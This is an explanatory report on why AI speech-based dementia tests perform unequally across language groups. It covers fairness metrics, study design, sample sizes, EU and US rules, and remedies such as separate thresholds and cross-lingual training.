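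If 80% of the English speakers but only 40% of the Spanish speakers are easy cases, the model's accuracy is:

- English: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%
- Spanish: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%

More Spanish training data would not close this gap, because the model already makes the best possible use of pauses. The model would need other information, such as memory test results. Something similar may have happened in Pérez-Toro's study if the Chilean patients had milder disease.

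Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking for case mix by reweighting the data. In this example, you would give more weight to English speakers with medium pauses until they made up 60% of the English total, the same share as in Spanish. The weighted accuracy in English would then be 74%, the same as in Spanish, so case mix would explain the whole gap. If medium pauses were a sign of dementia in English but normal in Spanish, some of the gap would usually remain.

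In tests on US census data, information other than race or ethnicity explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether someone had a high income, but generally not when it predicted whether someone had public health insurance. Including a person's race or ethnicity in the model's input also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

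Reweighting can hide a bad model's part in the accuracy gap, though. For example, a model might label everyone with medium pauses as sick and be right about only 40% of them. Its accuracy would be 84% in English and 62% in Spanish, and case mix would again explain the whole gap. Yet a better model would help both groups, and Spanish speakers more.

The reweighting method can also hide a gap when a model receives whole speech recordings. No English recording resembles a Spanish one, so reweighting the combined data to match the Spanish speakers would leave only the Spanish speakers. You would then be comparing them with themselves and would find no unexplained gap, however badly the model did. The method is more useful for a few measurements whose values overlap between languages, such as pause length.

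Even if case mix fully explains a gap in accuracy, the tool may still be unfair. One group's cases may be harder because of unequal schooling or health care, and an unavoidable error leaves a patient no better off than an avoidable one.

### When equal scores hide harm

A model can satisfy a fairness criterion by performing equally badly for every group. If it classifies every person as healthy, its sensitivity and false positive rate are both zero in every language, so it satisfies equalised odds.

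A hospital could also equalise the scores by making them worse for one group. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in English, but 60% and 40% in Spanish. If the hospital replaced a random two thirds of the English results with coin tosses, sensitivity in English would fall to 60% and the false positive rate would rise to 40%. The model would then satisfy equalised odds, but its results for Spanish speakers would be no more accurate.

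Hardt and colleagues might reply that the loss of accuracy for English speakers is partly intentional. If a company can't use its model's full accuracy for English speakers until the model works equally well for others, it has a reason to collect better data. That argument is more convincing for loans, one of their main examples, because the lender bears much of the cost. In medicine, the lower accuracy would lead to missed diagnoses among English-speaking patients.

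The people in a study may also differ from those who will use the tool. Suppose a model detects 80% of advanced dementia cases but only 50% of early ones among Spanish speakers. If half of the Spanish-speaking patients with dementia have early disease, but only the advanced cases reach the study clinic, the measured sensitivity is 80% while the true figure is 65%. A study that also found 80% sensitivity in English would wrongly suggest that the two groups were equal. Pfohl and colleagues point out that you can't detect this kind of error from the collected data unless you know how people entered the sample.

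Averages can also hide differences. Haghbin and colleagues calculated separate error rates for healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease, then averaged them. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90%, 30% and 60% of these groups in one language, and 60% of each group in another. The average is 60% in both languages, but people with mild cognitive impairment are half as likely to get the right diagnosis in the first.

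Error rates don't show why errors happen. Two models might wrongly flag the same Somali speakers, one because of noise in recordings made at a community centre and the other because it treats foreign place names as a sign of dementia. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests based only on predictions, true outcomes and group membership can't always distinguish situations that people would judge differently. To tell these two models apart, someone would have to change the recordings or transcripts and see whether the predictions changed.

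### A good AUC doesn't settle it

A model can have the same AUC in two languages and still give very different error rates at a fixed threshold, as in the earlier example where everyone in the new language scored 1.0 higher. So even if the timing model's AUC of 0.75 in Spanish is accurate, a threshold chosen on English data could give far too many false alarms or miss most patients.

Separate thresholds for each language would fix a simple shift like this, but equal AUCs don't guarantee that they will always be enough. Imagine two languages in which the model makes different kinds of mistakes:

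- In language A, half of the patients score higher than every healthy person. The other half are indistinguishable from healthy people.
- In language B, half of the healthy people score lower than every patient. The other half are indistinguishable from patients.

The AUC is 0.75 in both languages, because half of all comparisons between a patient and a healthy person are always right and the rest are right half the time. Suppose the clinic sets a separate threshold for each language to detect 90% of patients in both. It would have to flag 80% of healthy people in language A but only 45% in language B.

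## How should a test across language groups be designed and reported?

To find out whether changing the language makes a model less accurate, researchers need to keep everything else the same. Ideally, they would record speakers of both languages at the same clinics, with the same equipment, task and diagnostic procedure, and test some bilingual people in both languages. None of the studies described so far did all of this. Most were also too small to detect a modest gap. US and EU rules on medical AI address bias, but they don't specifically require developers to report accuracy by language.

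### Separating language from everything else

Suppose two memory clinics in Montreal, A and B, each treat both English and French speakers. Researchers train a dementia model on English speakers at clinic A and test it on four groups of new people:

| | English speakers | French speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | Nothing has changed | Only the language group has changed |
| Clinic B | Only the clinic has changed | Both have changed |

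If the AUC at clinic A is 0.85 for English speakers and 0.84 for French speakers, but only 0.78 for English speakers at clinic B, changing the clinic lowers the AUC more than changing the language. Most between-language studies have compared only speakers of one language at one clinic with speakers of another language at a different clinic, so they can't separate the effect of language from the effect of clinic. If no clinic treats both language groups, researchers can at least add a second site in the training language, as Kopar and colleagues did in Spanish.

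Each part of the design rules out a different explanation for a gap:

| Part of the design | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same clinics | Differences in referral and background noise |
| Same equipment and file format | Differences between microphones or compression methods |
| Same task and instructions | Differences in what people had to do |
| Same diagnostic procedure | Different definitions of the disease |
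| Sick and healthy people in every language | A model that uses language as a clue to the diagnosis |
| Training and testing in both directions | One group being harder to diagnose with any model |
| Bilingual people tested in both languages | Differences between people, such as schooling or severity |

Researchers should use the same software, as well as the same equipment, for every group. Saunders and colleagues note that noise reduction and compression on video-call platforms can affect which acoustic features researchers can measure reliably. Reading tasks are a poor choice if one group reads less well than another, and examiners should wait the same amount of time in every group before prompting a silent participant.

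Clinicians should diagnose everyone by the same criteria, without seeing the model's scores. An MMSE cutoff may not mean the same thing in both groups, so it would help to add a blood test or brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. These tests won't be practical everywhere. Saunders and colleagues report strong cultural beliefs against blood-based screening in Ghana, and if many people refused the test, those who accepted might not be typical.

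### Why test in both directions?

Researchers usually measure a loss of accuracy by comparing a model's score in the language it was trained on with its score in a new one. This can exaggerate the loss if the new group is harder to diagnose. In the 2023 study of three languages by Pérez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, the average of sensitivity and specificity for English-trained models was 82% on English speakers and 57% on German speakers, a drop of 25 points. German-trained models reached only 70% on the German speakers, so training on English instead of German accounted for 13 points, about half of the drop.

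Even those 13 points may not all come from language, because the German-trained models also learned from recordings made under German conditions. In the Montreal design, the French-trained and English-trained models would learn from recordings made at the same clinics. Researchers should give both models the same number of training participants, since a model trained on more people will tend to do better regardless of language.

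### The same person in two languages

French and English speakers may differ in schooling, culture or how early they seek help, even at the same clinic. Testing bilingual participants in both languages avoids this problem, because each person's schooling and stage of disease are the same in both. If a model correctly flags a patient in English but misses the same patient in French, those differences cannot be the reason.

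Half of the participants should start in English and half in French, because otherwise practice or tiredness could look like an effect of language. Researchers should also include both people who are stronger in French and people who are stronger in English. A healthy person who learned English at 40 may pause more in English, which is an effect of speaking a second language rather than of English itself.

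More than half of the world's population speaks more than one language, according to Saunders and colleagues, so bilingual people are not an unusual group to recruit. They can be harder to test, because people from multilingual households often switch languages. They may also differ from people who speak only French, so they should supplement the French-speaking group rather than replace it.

### Control tests

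Before trusting a model's score, researchers should check whether something simpler could have produced it.

Researchers can check whether a model is relying on recording conditions by giving it only the silent parts of each recording. If it still separates patients from controls, as it did in the original Pitt corpus, the recording conditions may differ between the two groups. Researchers should run this test separately in each language, because the problem could affect only one of them. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't rule the problem out, and a higher AUC could come from breathing or the length of pauses. Cutting the silent parts to equal length would remove differences in pause length.

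Another check is to train a model on age, sex and site alone. If it does as well as the speech model, as a similar baseline did for depression in Oldenburg, the study has not shown that speech adds anything. A speech model that beats this baseline could still be relying partly on the same information, so researchers should also add speech to the baseline and measure how much the prediction improves.

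Researchers can also train a classifier to predict a person's language from the features that the disease model uses. They should use only healthy people, so that differences in disease don't help the classifier. With equal numbers of English and French speakers, random guessing would be right half the time. A much higher accuracy means that the features contain information about language, but it doesn't prove that the disease model uses it. Researchers can then compare the disease scores of healthy English and French speakers. If one group scores much higher, a single threshold will give that group more false alarms.

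The classifier must compare people recorded at the same clinics. Otherwise it may recognise the microphone instead of the language.

Researchers can randomly shuffle the diagnoses among people, giving all of a person's recordings the same new label, and retrain the model. The average AUC over many shuffles should be about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, some people probably appear in both the training and test data.

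All these checks lose much of their value if researchers keep adjusting the model after seeing the test results. They should finalize the features, settings and threshold before testing.

### How many people does a test need?

Suppose a model's true false positive rates are p₁ in one language group and p₂ in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of healthy people needed in each group is approximately:

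n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 comes from the chosen significance level and 0.842 from the chosen chance of detection. For rates of 13% and 33%, similar to those Pahar and colleagues found, the formula gives 66 people per group, and a slightly more careful version gives 69. For rates of 13% and 18%, both versions give about 820 per group. Detecting this smaller gap, a quarter the size of the first, takes about 12 times as many people.

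The same approach works for sensitivity, and the standard error of Hanley and McNeil gives a figure for the AUC:

| True values in the two groups | Needed in each language group |
|---|---|
| False positive rates of 13% and 33% | 70 healthy people |
| False positive rates of 13% and 18% | 820 healthy people |
| Sensitivities of 80% and 60% | 80 patients |
| Sensitivities of 80% and 70% | 290 patients |
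| AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 | 180 patients and 180 healthy people |

Pahar's comparison of 202 multilingual with 219 monolingual speakers was large enough to detect a 20-point gap. But each of the four communities had only about 50 people, and a study with groups of that size would detect a difference between 13% and 33% only about two times in three. Pérez-Toro's English test had only about 12 patients, so the study could have missed even a large difference in sensitivity between the languages.

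People with the condition are usually harder to recruit than people without it. If 10% of the people who come to a clinic have dementia, researchers would have to test about 800 people in each language to find 80 with dementia. They could recruit extra people with dementia instead, but then the share of flagged people who have dementia would be higher in the study than in the clinic.

A study needs fewer participants if they are bilingual, because each person serves as their own comparison. To detect a difference between false positive rates of 13% in one language and 33% in the other, a study would need between about 37 and 71 healthy bilingual people, compared with 140 people split between two separate groups. The lower figure applies if everyone wrongly flagged in the language with the lower rate is also wrongly flagged in the other, and the higher figure applies if errors in the two languages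 are unrelated.

Showing that there is no important gap also takes a large study. If the false positive rate really is 13% in both groups, researchers would need about 710 healthy people per group for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes a rate 5 percentage points higher in the second group.

### What should a study report?

The most useful result to report is each language group's confusion matrix at the threshold clinics will use. From it, readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and F1, as well as the scores that would result from flagging every patient. AUC and calibration add information that can't be calculated from these counts.

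A report might look like this for an imaginary model whose threshold was chosen on English speakers. Each group has 150 patients and 150 healthy controls, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | English speakers | French speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 120 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
| Healthy people flagged | 30 of 150 | 66 of 150 |
| Sensitivity | 80% (73% to 86%) | 90% (84% to 94%) |
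| False positive rate | 20% (14% to 27%) | 44% (36% to 52%) |
| AUC | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) |
| Average predicted risk | 50% | 63% |
| Share who were sick | 50% | 50% |

The AUCs are similar, so the model ranks French speakers nearly as well as English speakers. But it overestimates French speakers' risk, and healthy French speakers get more than twice as many false alarms as healthy English speakers. A higher threshold for French speakers would probably fix much of this.

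A study should report how many people in each group could not finish the test or made recordings that the software couldn't process. Those people are missing from the confusion matrix, so a model can look accurate in French just because it produced no score for the French speakers who were hardest to assess. The study should also report each group's first language, the language of the test and how well the participants spoke it.

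Two sets of guidelines already ask for much of this. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to:

- explain how they chose the sample size
- describe whether they processed the data and assessed the diagnosis in the same way across sociodemographic groups
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups
- describe anything they did to make the model fairer.

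STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health datasets, also covers the earlier stage of creating a dataset. It recommends that dataset creators document where the data came from, which groups are included, which are missing, and any biases they know of. Dataset users should identify in advance which groups a model might harm, then compare its performance across them. Both sets of guidelines leave researchers to decide whether language is one of the characteristics worth checking.

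Other teams can rerun the control tests only if they can get the recordings. Saunders and colleagues found that researchers sometimes leave data sharing out of the original consent form, and recommend explaining it to participants and asking for their consent from the start, even if agreeing is optional.

### What does EU law require?

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and to take account of the place and setting where the system will be used. High-risk systems generally include diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them.

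Article 10 doesn't mention language, but a company that sells a speech test to Spanish hospitals would struggle to argue that recordings of English speakers alone were representative. Language could also matter under the ban on discrimination, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language.

These rules don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that developers need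 in order to comply. It also lets the European Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the final duties for medical devices could change. Existing medical-device law applies in the meantime.

The amendment could make it easier to test for bias. Data on health and ethnicity are among the personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals.

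### What does US law require?

About 28.5 million US residents aged five and older had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Most of them will never take an AI speech test for dementia, but even a small testing programme could affect many people. A gap of 20 percentage points in false positive rates would mean 200,000 extra false positives for every million people tested who don't have dementia.

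Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The current regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this to "patient care decision support tools", including any software that supports clinical decisions. Hospitals must not use such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. The rule doesn't prescribe how to do this, as a letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains.

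A tool that discriminated against Spanish speakers could break the rule, even though the provision on decision support tools doesn't name language. This is because the regulation defines national origin to include the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group, and hospitals' non-discrimination policies must explicitly cover limited English proficiency and primary language.

It is less clear whether a hospital has to look for the problem. If a model takes a patient's first language as an input, that input probably measures national origin. A voice recording can reveal the same information, but whether it "measures" national origin is debatable. The duty to investigate might therefore apply to a model that uses a separate threshold for Spanish speakers, but not to one that does not account for language and gives Spanish speakers more false alarms.

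The regulation does address language in its rules on access to care. Hospitals must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access, and a qualified human must review machine translations when accuracy is essential. A hospital that used AI to translate a dementia test into Spanish would probably need such a review. But a good translation of the instructions doesn't show that the model can diagnose dementia in Spanish speakers.

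The regulation on decision support tools is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the wider rule, but the rest of the rule remains, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections based on national origin.

However, a change the following month may make unintended gaps harder to challenge. HHS ended liability under its Title VI regulations for "disparate impact", where a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Title VI is an older civil rights law that covers race, colour and national origin. HHS will now treat statistical gaps only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that bought a speech test without knowing that it worked badly for Spanish speakers would have a stronger defence under Title VI than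 before.

HHS has removed the prohibition on methods with discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations, but the effect on Section 1557 is uncertain. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, describes the change as limited to Title VI. However, the Section 1557 regulation requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which used to include this one. The Section 1557 regulation still contains a general ban on discrimination and separate duties on decision support tools, and a court may have to settle how far these cover unintended gaps in accuracy.

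The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the developers of medical devices rather than hospitals. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends testing a device on data that represent its intended users and reporting performance for relevant subgroups. The draft is not binding, and an FDA agenda put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority documents. Its examples of subgroups include sex, age, race and ethnicity, but apparently not language, so a company could report results for all of them without comparing English speakers with Spanish speakers.

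## What narrows the gap between language groups?

No method has yet closed the gap reliably. Rescaling a model's inputs or adjusting its decision threshold takes little data, but it helps only if the disease affects the features the same way in both languages. Retraining the model on data from patients who speak the new language can help more, but most tests included so few people that a real improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. Some methods have also helped one group but left another worse off.

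### Features that should work in any language

The approach that needs the least data uses no training recordings in the new language. Researchers build the model only from features that should mean the same in every language, such as the length of pauses. In *Cross-Lingual Features for Alzheimer's Dementia Detection from Speech*, Melistas, Kapelonis and colleagues (2023) combined pauses, acoustic features, speaking rate and the share of very common words with each person's age, sex and education. They trained a model on English speakers describing a picture and tested it on 271 Spanish speakers reading a passage aloud.

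The English-trained model had a macro-F1 of 0.63, nearly as high as the 0.65 for a model trained on Spanish speakers with the same features. A coin toss would score about 0.47, so neither model was very accurate.

Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*, looked for shared features in five datasets of English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese speech. They trained separate models on each dataset, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.79, and checked which features the models relied on. Average pause length was among the top 20 features in four of the five datasets. Pitch was less consistent. The models tended to use pitch variation in English and Spanish, but relied more on where the pitch fell within a musical octave in Mandarin and Japanese.

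A feature can be important in every language and still not transfer. For example, pauses could be important to two models even if one treats long pauses as a sign of disease and the other treats them as a sign of health. Ikeuchi and colleagues did not test any model on a language other than the one it was trained on. They had only one dataset each for Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, so the differences in pitch could come from the tasks or the recordings.

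### Rescaling to healthy speakers

In the earlier worked example, everyone in the new language scored 1.0 higher, and the false positive rate rose from 27% to 66%. Researchers could undo this by recording healthy speakers of the new language and calculating z-scores from their average and standard deviation instead of the training group's.

This needs no patients, but estimating the average well takes a fair number of healthy volunteers. With 50 speakers, the false positive rate in the example would end up between about 19% and 37% in 19 out of 20 attempts. With four, it could be anywhere from 6% to 65%.

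Rescaling fails if the disease has a different effect in the new language. If patients use fewer pronouns than healthy people instead of more, as in the Bengali study, rescaling won't reverse that difference. Rescaling can also add errors if the volunteers had better microphones or more schooling than the people who come to the clinic.

Adding the recordings of healthy speakers to the training data is riskier because the model may learn to associate the new language with health, as Hernandez's Parkinson's models seem to have done.

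### Should each language have its own threshold?

A clinic can also keep the same model and choose a new threshold for speakers of the new language. Testing healthy volunteers is enough to set the false positive rate, but without testing patients, the clinic can't know how many cases the new threshold misses. That number is unknown for the lower MoCA threshold tried in Yorkshire.

Separate thresholds for each language group make sense when the same score corresponds to different true risks. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%. If a 20% prediction is accurate for English speakers but Spanish speakers who receive it have a true risk of 8%, a single threshold sends many Spanish speakers for tests they don't need. Doctors already interpret cognitive test scores by age and education for a similar reason.

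Separate thresholds for each language group are harder to defend when the predictions are accurate in both groups. If a clinic raised the referral threshold for Spanish speakers to 35%, perhaps to even out the false positive rates, it would send home a Spanish speaker with a 30% risk but refer an English speaker with the same risk.

A clinic should check calibration in each language first. If the predicted risks are wrong for one group, the clinic can correct them and then apply the same risk threshold to everyone. Error rates may still differ if the disease is more common in one group, but people with the same risk will get the same decision.

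There are also practical objections to using separate thresholds. A bilingual person could be above one threshold and below the other, and someone would have to decide which applies. Some groups may be too small to set a threshold reliably, as with the chest X-ray models. And an adjustment that works in one place can widen the gap elsewhere, as Schrouff and colleagues found in the heart units.

Haghbin and colleagues found that setting separate thresholds for each group had no measurable effect on the results of Spanish speakers. They first recalibrated the predictions for each group, then chose thresholds to bring the groups' error rates closer together. But they had only 56 Spanish speakers for this step, spread over three diagnoses, which may be too few. The model may also have ranked Spanish speakers too inaccurately for any threshold to help.

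### Eight recordings in Greek

The best-known test of adapting a model with a few labelled examples is ADReSS-M, a 2023 competition with 24 teams. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2024) report in *An Overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge* that the teams received 237 recordings of English speakers describing the Cookie Theft picture and eight Greek recordings, four of them from patients. The teams had to diagnose 46 other Greek speakers, 22 with Alzheimer's disease and 24 without. The Greek speakers described a different picture, of a lion and a cub.

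The table shows the published results. The organisers' baseline used standard acoustic features, age and sex, and its training data included no Greek speakers.

| Entry | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Konkuk University and Voinosis | 40 of 46 | 87.0% (74% to 94%) |
| KU Leuven | 38 of 46 | 82.6% (69% to 91%) |
| Melistas and colleagues | 36 of 46 | 78.3% (64% to 88%) |
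| University of Science and Technology of China | 34 of 46 | 73.9% (60% to 84%) |
| Organisers' baseline | 34 of 46 | 73.9% (60% to 84%) |
| University of Alberta and Athena Research Centre | 32 of 46 | 69.6% (55% to 81%) |
| Tsinghua University | 32 of 46 | 69.6% (55% to 81%) |

All the intervals overlap, so the competition is weak evidence about which method is best. Two of the official top five teams were less accurate than the baseline. They ranked highly because the competition also judged how well teams predicted MMSE scores.

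The KU Leuven entry shows how a team can use eight recordings. Tamm and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection from Spontaneous Speech*, used a very small model, with only 767 adjustable numbers, which limits overfitting. Its inputs were acoustic features from ten segments of each recording, plus age, sex and education. They trained it in three steps:

1. They trained the model on English speakers five times, from different random starting points, and kept the version with the lowest error on the eight Greek recordings.
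2. They continued training on a mixture in which every fifth example was Greek. Four of the Greek recordings were for training and the other four helped to decide when to stop.
3. They repeated the second step with the two sets of four swapped, then averaged the two resulting models.

The rules allowed five attempts, so the team ran the whole procedure five times. The accuracies were 71.7%, 73.9%, 76.1%, 80.4% and 82.6%, averaging 77%. The well-known 82.6% is the best of five results from the same method. On average, the method diagnosed only one or two more people correctly than a baseline trained on no Greek speakers. Even the best run missed six of the 22 patients.

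Age may explain part of everyone's success. The Greek patients were almost seven years older than the Greek controls on average, while the gap in the English data was about three years. If the ages were roughly normally distributed, a model given only a Greek speaker's age could have been right about 68% of the time.

The winning team combined acoustic features with measures of pauses and hesitations, and found that the pause and hesitation measures carried over better. It also had the model learn from the English speakers' MMSE scores. The Tsinghua team tried translating the Greek speech into English and classifying the text, but the F1 was only 0.55, partly because the two pictures called for different words. But Luz and colleagues cite a study of English and French in which features based on meaning generalised best and features of how people spoke generalised poorly.

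Greek may also be a fairly easy case. Floresca and colleagues point out that it shares many properties with English, as both are Indo-European languages, so the results may not apply to a more distant language such as Filipino.

### Have later systems done better?

Larger models have not clearly improved on the Greek results. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Whisper-Based Multilingual Alzheimer's Disease Detection and Improvements for Low-Resource Language*, adapted the speech recognition model Whisper to detect the disease in English, Chinese and Spanish. It was right for about 81% of the test samples in those languages. The table shows its accuracy on the 46 Greek speakers when ten versions of the model voted:

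| Training | Accuracy in Greek |
|---|---|
| English, Chinese and Spanish | 57% |
| The same, plus the eight Greek recordings | 61% |
| With age, sex and education as well | 67% |

The best single version reached 72%, still below the 2023 baseline. Some of the improvements are probably luck. For example, adding people's sex seemed to produce three more correct diagnoses, although women made up about three quarters of both the patients and the controls.

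A few dozen examples may be more useful than eight. When Melistas and colleagues added about 27 Spanish speakers to their English training data, macro-F1 with their largest feature set rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Doubling the number of Spanish speakers raised it to 0.66, but adding half of all the Spanish speakers brought no further gain.

The benefit of training on more than one language seems to depend on the languages, or at least on the datasets. Zheng's undergraduate thesis, *Speech-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairments in Older Adults* (2025), used recordings of 156 English, 62 Greek and 86 Slovak speakers. Adding some Greek recordings to the English training data raised the AUC in Greek from 0.57 to 0.77, compared with 0.63 for a model trained only on Greek. But adding English recordings to the Greek or Slovak training data hardly changed the AUC in English.

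Another method in the thesis was to train a model on English and then on Slovak alone. The AUC in Slovak fell at first, then settled at 0.73 after almost two hours of Slovak speech, little better than the 0.70 the model had scored with English training alone.

Haghbin and colleagues' two models initially classified every Mandarin speaker as having mild cognitive impairment. Adapting the models with recordings of 51 Mandarin speakers improved the results greatly, to an F1 of about 0.83, but the test group had only 19 people. Ikeuchi and colleagues trained their own models on the same collection, using only acoustic features, and got an AUC of 0.67.

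### Training on several languages

If researchers have data from speakers of different languages, they can train one model on all of it. This was the aim of TAUKADIAL, a 2024 competition on detecting mild cognitive impairment in English and Mandarin speakers. Both languages were in the training data, so the competition did not test whether models transfer to a new language.

The organisers' baseline scored the same in Chinese and English, mainly because it barely worked in either. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (Luz, De La Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that its average of sensitivity and specificity was 60% in both languages, where chance is 50%. This was the best result from seven sets of features on a test group of about 40 people, and the same features scored 51% in cross-validation on the training data. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions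 for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that several other systems did better in cross-validation but scored below 60% on the test data.

Combining languages can also make a model worse. Parola's multi-language models for schizophrenia were less accurate than models trained and tested on one language. In *MultiConAD*, Shakeri, Farmanbar and Balog (2025) combined 16 dementia datasets in English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek, and found that some languages benefited from joint training while others did better with their own model. Ikeuchi and colleagues warn that mixing languages and tasks can hide the signs of disease. If patients are more common in one language's data than in another's, the model can also use the language itself to predict who is a patient.

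Adversarial training can keep a model from using a patient's language as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A second network learns to identify the language from the main model's internal representation, while the main model learns to detect the disease without revealing the language. Girish and colleagues used this method in a system that combines sound and transcripts. They trained it on three languages at a time and tested it on a fourth. Average accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 74.5% without adversarial training.

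The 87.0% comes from the best of 20 combinations of speech and text models, but the worst still reached 82%, so choosing the best made little difference. This is the most promising between-language result for dementia so far, though recording conditions may have raised the figure. Other teams have had less success with the method. In the study by Haghbin and colleagues, adversarial training left the major gaps between groups almost unchanged.

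A separate model for each language avoids mixing the data, but it needs the most patients. Zheng's Greek model, with only 62 Greek speakers, performed worse than one that was also trained on English. A compromise is to replace only the part of the model that handles text. Haghbin and colleagues did this for Spanish, and their model's average sensitivity across the three diagnoses rose from 45% to 53%. For languages with very little data, translation may help. Floresca and colleagues cite a study of Amis, an indigenous language of Taiwan, in which adding translated English transcripts to a set of 80 improved accuracy.

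### Helping one group at another's expense

Haghbin and colleagues compared many remedies on the same two models, so their study helps show which groups each remedy benefits or harms. One remedy, reweighting, gives more weight during training to errors on rare combinations of group and diagnosis, such as Spanish speakers with mild cognitive impairment. Another, voice conversion, creates extra training examples by putting one person's words in another person's voice.

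The table shows average sensitivity across the three diagnoses, before and after each remedy:

| Remedy | Model | Target group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by language | Whisper-based | Spanish speakers: 48% → 54% | English speakers: 62% → 68% |
| Reweighting by age, plus voice conversion for people over 80 | Sound and transcript | Over 80: 46% → 61% | English speakers: 57% → 66%; Spanish speakers: 45% → 43% |
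| Reweighting by sex | Sound and transcript | Women: 58% → 72% | Men: 57% → 62% |
| Separate thresholds by age | Whisper-based | Over 80: 46% → 59% | Aged 46 to 65: about 80% → 68% |

Reweighting was the most consistent remedy and often helped every group, but it didn't always narrow the gaps between them. Reweighting by language helped English speakers about as much as Spanish speakers, so the gap between them stayed at about 14 points. Reweighting by sex created a ten-point gap where there had been almost none.

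The combination that worked best for people over 80 nearly doubled the gap between English and Spanish speakers, from 12 to 23 points. A developer who compared only age groups would have considered it a success. None of the methods for creating extra examples, including voice conversion, helped Spanish speakers, perhaps because most of them had only read sentences aloud. More recordings of the same task can't supply the information a picture description would.

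These figures are less precise than they look. The test data included only 79 Spanish speakers, so a gain of six points could come from a few people. The published error ranges show how much the results varied when the researchers retrained the models, not how much they would vary with a different group of patients.

### Levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group gets worse results, as when English results were replaced with coin tosses in the earlier example. Philosophers call this levelling down. The separate age thresholds in the table did this in part. People over 80 gained about 13 points, while the youngest group lost roughly as many. Whether that is a good trade depends on the size of each group and how much harm a missed diagnosis does at each age.

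It is much harder to justify when nobody gains. Zheng trained one model on English, Greek and Slovak, with and without adversarial training, and got these AUCs:

| Test language | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Greek | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Slovak | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between language groups, but the model's AUC fell in all three languages. The datasets were small and the results varied a lot between test groups, so the drops may be due to chance. If they are real, the training may have removed signs of disease along with signs of language, as Zheng suggests.

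Reporting each group's results before and after a remedy would show changes that the gap alone can hide. For example, reweighting by language left the gap almost unchanged, but the model detected more disease in both groups.
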